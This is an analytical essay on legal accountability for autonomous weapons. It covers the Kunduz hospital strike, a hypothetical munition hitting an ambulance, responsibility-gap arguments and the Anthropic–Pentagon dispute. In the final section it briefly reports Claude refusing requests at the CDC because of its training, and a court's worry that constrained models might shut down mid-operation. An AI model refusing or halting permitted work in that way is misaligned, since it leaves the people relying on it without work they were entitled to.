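On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130 gunship fired on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for about half an hour and killed 42 patients, carers and staff. Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), the medical charity that ran the hospital, had given the US military the hospital's coordinates. The crew had taken off in a hurry without a full briefing or the list of protected sites. They were looking for a building the Taliban had seized, about 400 metres from the hospital, but the coordinates they received led them to an open field, so they fired on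 the nearest large building that seemed to match the description. MSF phoned the military during the attack, but the crew kept firing for many more minutes.

General Joseph Votel, then head of US Central Command, announced the findings in April 2016. Investigators concluded that some of those involved had broken the law of war and their own rules of engagement. The military disciplined 16 people, including a general, with measures such as reprimands, counselling and removal from command. It charged nobody with a crime, and Votel said that people typically reserve the term "war crime" for intentional acts. MSF disagreed that intent settled the matter and asked for an independent international inquiry. The inquiry needed the consent of the American and Afghan governments and never took place. The United States paid $6,000 for each person killed and $3,000 for each person wounded, and set aside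 $5.7 million to rebuild the hospital.

The fair comparison for autonomous weapons is with this record, not with an ideal in which a court punishes someone for every wrongful death.

### The ambulance and the law on intent

Suppose an American company makes the tank-hunting munition from earlier sections, and the US Army uses it in a war between states. Version 8 of the software adds trucks carrying rocket launchers to the target list. Soon after the update, a munition dives into an ambulance marked with a red cross and kills the driver, a medic and a patient. Nobody could lawfully have chosen this target, but who is to blame depends on how the mistake happened.

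The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against medical vehicles that display the emblem. The accused must have meant to attack the vehicle or have known that this would happen "in the ordinary course of events", which ICC judges have read as virtual certainty. Additional Protocol I sets a lower threshold for some serious attacks on civilians. They must be "wilful", and the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in 2003 that this includes recklessness, or consciously taking an unjustified risk. Negligence, or failing to notice a risk that a careful person would have noticed, is not enough under either treaty.

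The United States has joined neither treaty. The ICC nevertheless claims jurisdiction over crimes committed on its members' territory, whatever the nationality of the accused, but the United States rejects that claim. American military law has its own offences, some of which require only negligence.

### The designer hid a fault

In the first version of the story, the company tests version 8 on 200 pictures of ambulances, and it labels 30 of them as rocket-launcher trucks. A manager deletes the result from the test report. The Army's own testers try five ambulances and the software gets all five right, which would happen about 44% of the time with a 15% error rate (0.85⁵). The commander and the operator have no reason to doubt the munition, so they have committed no crime and broken no military duty.

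The manager deserves most of the blame but would be hard to convict of a war crime. Under the Rome Statute, someone who helps with a crime must act for the purpose of making it easier. The manager's purpose was to sell munitions, not to destroy ambulances, and nobody at the front committed a crime that he could have helped with. A prosecutor might argue instead that he knew what would happen. If 40 ambulances passed in front of the munitions' cameras, the chance that the software would mislabel at least one was about 99.8%. But the prosecutor would also have to connect the deletion to an armed conflict, and it may have happened in peacetime. Fraud is a more promising charge because the company deceived its customer, but any money recovered would mostly go to the government rather than the families.

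The families could sue the company. American contractors have a defence from *Boyle*, a 1988 case about a Marine pilot who drowned because his helicopter's escape hatch opened outward, as the military's contract required. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026) restates its three conditions:

1. The United States approved precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
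3. The supplier warned the United States about the dangers they involved.

The company fails the third condition because it concealed the danger. It may also fail the first, since *Boyle* generally gives no protection if the specifications did not address the defect. A contract that required accurate recognition of rocket launchers but never mentioned ambulances would leave the company open to liability.

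Combat used to be a further obstacle to lawsuits. The US government is immune from claims that arise from wartime combat, and several lower courts had extended similar protection to contractors. In 1992, one of those courts dismissed a suit against the makers of the Aegis system on the USS Vincennes, which had shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people.

*Hencely* weakened this protection in April 2026. A Taliban operative employed under a contract with Fluor, a military contractor, built a suicide bomb at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan, partly with tools he checked out on the base. The Army blamed Fluor for failing to supervise him. Winston Hencely, a soldier badly injured when he confronted the bomber, sued the company. The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that federal law did not block his suit, because the government had neither ordered nor authorised what Fluor did.

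In the ambulance case, the Army ordered the flight but not the deletion of the test result, so the families' claim looks much stronger than it would have before April. It could still fail because Hencely was an American soldier suing over services on a base, and the courts have not yet decided whether the same reasoning applies to a foreign civilian hit by a weapon.

Justice Samuel Alito also warned in his dissent that such suits would lead courts to examine military decisions and sensitive documents, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026). The company would indeed argue that the Army should have tested more than five ambulances, and a court would then have to judge how the Army tests its weapons. Congress could restore the protection by statute, as it has done for contractors in atomic weapons testing. In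 the meantime, according to Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026), contractors were likely to reconsider their risks and prices.

### The commander ignored the tested limits

Suppose the company reported everything, and the certificate restricts version 8 to open desert. A commander who has read the certificate launches the munition over a town anyway. According to the test report, about one in three vehicles the software flags in mixed traffic like the town's will be civilian.

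The commander would probably not be convicted at the ICC, because a one-in-three risk is far from virtual certainty. The prosecution has a strong case under the recklessness standard, since he knew the risk and took it without a good reason. Judges can also infer intent to attack civilians from how someone used an indiscriminate weapon in a populated area, but one launch is weak evidence of such intent.

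If the commander never read the certificate, he was negligent and committed no war crime under either treaty. A commander who reads the warnings is therefore in more legal danger than one who doesn't, which gives commanders a reason not to read them. Military discipline can correct this incentive. American military law punishes negligent dereliction of duty, and Directive 3000.09 requires commanders to use a weapon consistently with its testing and certification. Military prosecutors could also consider a charge of involuntary manslaughter if he was grossly negligent. They charged nobody after the Kunduz strike, so a reprimand or loss of command is more likely.

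The company is in a much better position here than when it hid the fault, because it disclosed the danger and the Army chose to accept it.

### The operator saw a warning

In the third version, the munition is over open desert, within its limits, and the radio link works. Twelve seconds before impact, the operator's screen shows "possible medical vehicle", but the operator does not press the abort button.

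The version in which the operator recognised the ambulance and wanted it destroyed is the clearest war crime of the four. The operator launched the munition, could have stopped it, and had a duty to cancel the attack after recognising the ambulance. A defence lawyer might still argue that the software directed the attack. No court appears to have decided such a case.

More probably, the operator did not believe the warning. That would be understandable if 57 of the last 60 such warnings had been false, and an honest mistake of fact rules out intent. A disciplinary board could still find the operator careless, because aborting would have lost only one munition. The board should also find out who approved a warning that was wrong so often and appeared with only 12 seconds left. The Patriot operators of 2003 had similarly little time, and Central Command decided not to discipline them.

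The operator's state of mind also affects whether the commander is liable under the doctrine of command responsibility. A prosecutor has to prove that the commander had effective control over a subordinate who committed a crime, knew or should have known about the crime, and failed to prevent or punish it. If the commander learned that this operator had deliberately let earlier attacks on ambulances continue, and still kept him on duty, the commander could be convicted. If the operator made an honest mistake, he committed no crime, so the doctrine does not apply to the commander.

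Command responsibility does not apply to a commander's failure to control the munition either, although commentators sometimes suggest it does. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026) first argues that command responsibility fails for autonomous weapons because it was designed for human hierarchies, but later argues that it covers commanders who should have known a system was likely to commit violations. The first position is legally stronger, because Protocol I refers to breaches by a "subordinate", and a munition is equipment. A commander who launches a weapon he knows is defective may himself be guilty of a crime, but the prosecutor would then have to prove intent or recklessness, and showing that he "should have known" would not be enough.

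### Everyone took care

In the last version, the company thoroughly tested how the munition handles ambulances and reported the results. The munition passed all 299 independent trials in desert conditions. The commander chose a small area and a short window, and had seen no civilians nearby. Jamming cut the link, dust covered the red cross, and the software made a mistake.

Suppose the true rate of wrongful attacks is one in 200 launches. A munition with that rate would still get through 299 trials without a wrongful attack about 22% of the time (0.995²⁹⁹). In 1,000 launches, the Army should expect about five wrongful attacks. Nobody could have known which launches they would be or acted wrongly in any of them. A prosecutor could not use the statistics to prove intent, since armies also know that a share of artillery shells will land in the wrong place.

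The remaining question is whether the state is responsible. The strike can be attributed to the state because soldiers launched the munition, and international law treats what soldiers do on duty as the conduct of their state. The Lieber Institute therefore overstates the difficulty of attributing a weapon's unpredictable actions to a state. Establishing that the state broke a rule is harder than attributing the strike to it. The Army met its duty to take every feasible precaution. Lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake breaches the rule against attacking protected objects. The state would also be in breach if it had skipped a required legal review, but in this version it did the review.

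The families might receive no compensation even if a state clearly broke the law. States are generally immune from suits in one another's courts. The International Court of Justice confirmed in 2012 that this immunity protected Germany from Italian suits over Nazi war crimes. The United States allows some suits against itself in its own courts, but the exceptions for combat and for claims arising abroad would apply to the families. Their own government could demand compensation on their behalf, but they can't force it to. They might receive a voluntary payment, as the Kunduz families did.

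The table gives the likely result for each person or body in each version.

| | Hidden fault | Ignored limits | Ignored warning | Everyone careful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company manager | Fraud charge likely; war crime unlikely | No liability | No liability, unless he hid problems with the display | No liability |
| Commander | No liability | Discipline; war crime if recklessness is enough | Liable only if the operator committed a crime the commander should have prevented or punished | No liability |
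| Operator | No liability | Usually none, unless the order was plainly unlawful | War crime if deliberate; otherwise possible discipline | No liability |
| State | Disputed; depends on whether its own tests were adequate | Responsible | Responsible if the operator's failure broke the law of war | Disputed |
| Company, in a civil suit | Strong claim, with some legal obstacles | Weak claim | Weak claim, unless the display was defective | Weak claim |

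### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues in *Killer Robots* (2007) that nobody could justly be blamed for some of the deaths autonomous weapons cause. He holds that killing in war is permissible only if someone can be held responsible for it. In his view, programmers cannot fairly be blamed for choices a machine learned to make after they built it, provided they disclosed that this could happen. He argues that commanders cannot fairly be blamed for choices they could neither predict nor control, and that punishing the machine would be meaningless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them fully but are too young to bear the blame. He concludes that using these weapons would be unethical.

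*Mind the Gap* (2015), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, made a legal version of the argument. It argued that prosecutors would usually be unable to prove intent, that command responsibility would not fit a machine, and that immunities would defeat most civil suits in the United States. It called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. *Hencely* has since weakened the point about contractors' immunity, but the points about criminal law remain sound.

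One reply is that a person always chose to deploy the weapon. This works well for the hidden fault, the ignored limits and the ignored warning, where somebody behaved badly and the main difficulty is proving it or finding a charge that fits. It works less well when everyone took care. A commander should have to explain the choice to launch a well-tested weapon, but may have a good explanation. Sparrow was also considering machines that learn from experience and act on their own reasons. His argument applies less strongly to current munitions with fixed software, which are much more predictable.

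Defenders of autonomous weapons also point out that responsibility gaps exist when human soldiers choose the targets. Nobody went to prison for the Kunduz hospital strike, and a shell with a faulty fuse can kill a family without anyone being at fault. These examples are a good answer to the claim that autonomy creates the gap, but not to the claim that autonomy widens it. Investigators can ask whether a gun crew looked carefully before picking a target, but if software picked it, the equivalent mistake may be an omission from training images that someone assembled competently two years earlier.

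A wider accountability gap might still be worth accepting if the weapon made fewer mistakes. Suppose human crews carry out 20 wrongful attacks in every 1,000, two of which lead to a trial, while an autonomous weapon carries out ten, none of which leads to a trial. Rejecting the weapon because of the gap would mean ten more wrongful attacks and two more trials, which seems worse, at least for the people under attack. If the weapon makes as many mistakes as the crews, it offers no such benefit to offset the lost trials. The gap therefore matters most for weapons whose accuracy in real conditions is unproven, which currently include nearly all those that would operate near civilians.

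Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed in 2015 that a senior officer could accept responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does, as a condition of holding the post. This would guarantee that somebody had to answer to the public. It could justify dismissing the officer but not imprisoning them, because accepting responsibility in advance does not amount to the guilty mind that criminal law requires.

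### War torts, named people and a duty to report

In *War Torts* (2016), the American law professor Rebecca Crootof proposed making states pay for serious violations of the law of war by autonomous weapons, even if no individual was at fault. A tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can claim compensation. There is a precedent in a 1972 space treaty, which makes a state that launches a satellite liable for any damage the satellite does on the ground, however careful the state was. After a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite broke up over Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid three million Canadian dollars.

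Strict liability would compensate the ambulance families even when everyone took care, and it would give armies a financial reason to buy better software. The strength of that reason depends on the compensation per death. Suppose a $20 million improvement would cut wrongful attacks from one in 200 launches to one in 1,000. Over 10,000 launches, it would prevent 40 wrongful attacks and, at three deaths each, 120 deaths. At the Kunduz rate of $6,000 per death, the Army would save $720,000 in compensation, so the improvement would not pay for itself. At $1 million per death, it would save $120 million.

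*Law at the Speed of AI* raises the objection that strict liability for AI agents in general could deter people from using them unless they can trace and insure the exposure. This objection has less force for weapons because a large state can bear the costs itself. The more serious problems are that states would have to agree to the scheme, and that an enemy could blame a munition for deaths it did not cause, so a tribunal would need the launch records discussed in the section on Libya and Ukraine. Payment also assigns no blame, and a rich army might come to treat it as a running cost.

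Naming a person for each decision would help in assigning blame. Britain already names senior officers to answer for AI risk, but not for individual strikes. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, proposes a procedure for each strike that software recommends. The operator would read out the recommendation, its confidence score, the model's identifier and a note on where the data came from. The commander would acknowledge each item by name before authorising the strike. A second officer would have to approve riskier strikes, and a review afterwards would record which model was involved.

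In the ambulance case, a similar procedure would remove the advantage of not reading the certificate, because a commander who had to say "version 8, tested in open desert only" aloud could not later claim ignorance. But the procedure could also produce scapegoats. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs a crash. A named operator with 12 seconds and an unreliable warning would be a good example. As with the approval of targets in Gaza and Iran, naming the person who made a decision does little to establish responsibility unless that person had the time, information and authority to refuse.

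Developers could also have a legal duty to report faults to every army that uses their weapon, as carmakers must report safety defects. *Boyle* already gives contractors a small incentive to do this, because they lose their defence if they hide a danger. But the defence requires them to warn only of dangers they know about. A company that never tests its software on ambulances won't know of any such fault to report, so a reporting duty alone could discourage testing. The law would also have to require developers to test whether the weapon mistakes each type of legally protected vehicle for a target.

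### A supplier that tried to limit use: Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's contract terms barred the US military from using its AI model, Claude, for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon had accepted these terms for some time, according to *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

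Anthropic's argument about weapons mainly concerned reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude could not reliably conduct lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. He said the limits came from knowing how the models fail, not from second-guessing military operations, and he offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. In effect, Anthropic declared the limits of the conditions it had tested and made them binding.

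The Pentagon objected to the binding part. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" at a February 2026 meeting, but said other vendors would never hold a veto over his department. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote that Anthropic wanted "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He based this on a December 2025 meeting at which, he said, the company's leaders had told officials to call Anthropic in real time if they needed an exception. Few commanders could accept having to make such a call during a battle.

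The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that decisions about war should stay with officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a vendor that can withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it means no harm. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said much the same in a post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

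On 27 February, after Anthropic refused to give way, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth told military contractors to stop doing business with the company and designated it a supply-chain risk under two laws.

These measures went well beyond choosing another supplier, and the courts have disagreed about them. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of the designations and the wider bans as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. She noted that a few days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to declare the company essential to national security, and that the day after it, Michael wrote "we are very close here" about a contract. She accepted that the Pentagon may choose any vendor it likes. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

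In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the court found "ample support" for the label. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority rejected the claim of retaliation and thought it reasonable to fear that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail.

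The evidence before Lin gives that fear only limited support. Anthropic cannot see, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government's testers can examine each new model before use. A model could still refuse a request because of its training. This happened in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the agency to correct the problem.

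Anthropic could not monitor or enforce its terms, so the terms could not have physically stopped anyone from putting Claude in a weapon. They would have mattered more after an unlawful strike. If the Army had used Claude to choose targets and it had picked an ambulance, Amodei's emails would have been strong evidence that the company had warned of the risk and that officials who read them knew about it. A plain written warning would have done nearly as much without giving the supplier a say in operations. But it would have left the customer free to go ahead, and Anthropic did not want its model used this way at all.

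On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The company argues that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.
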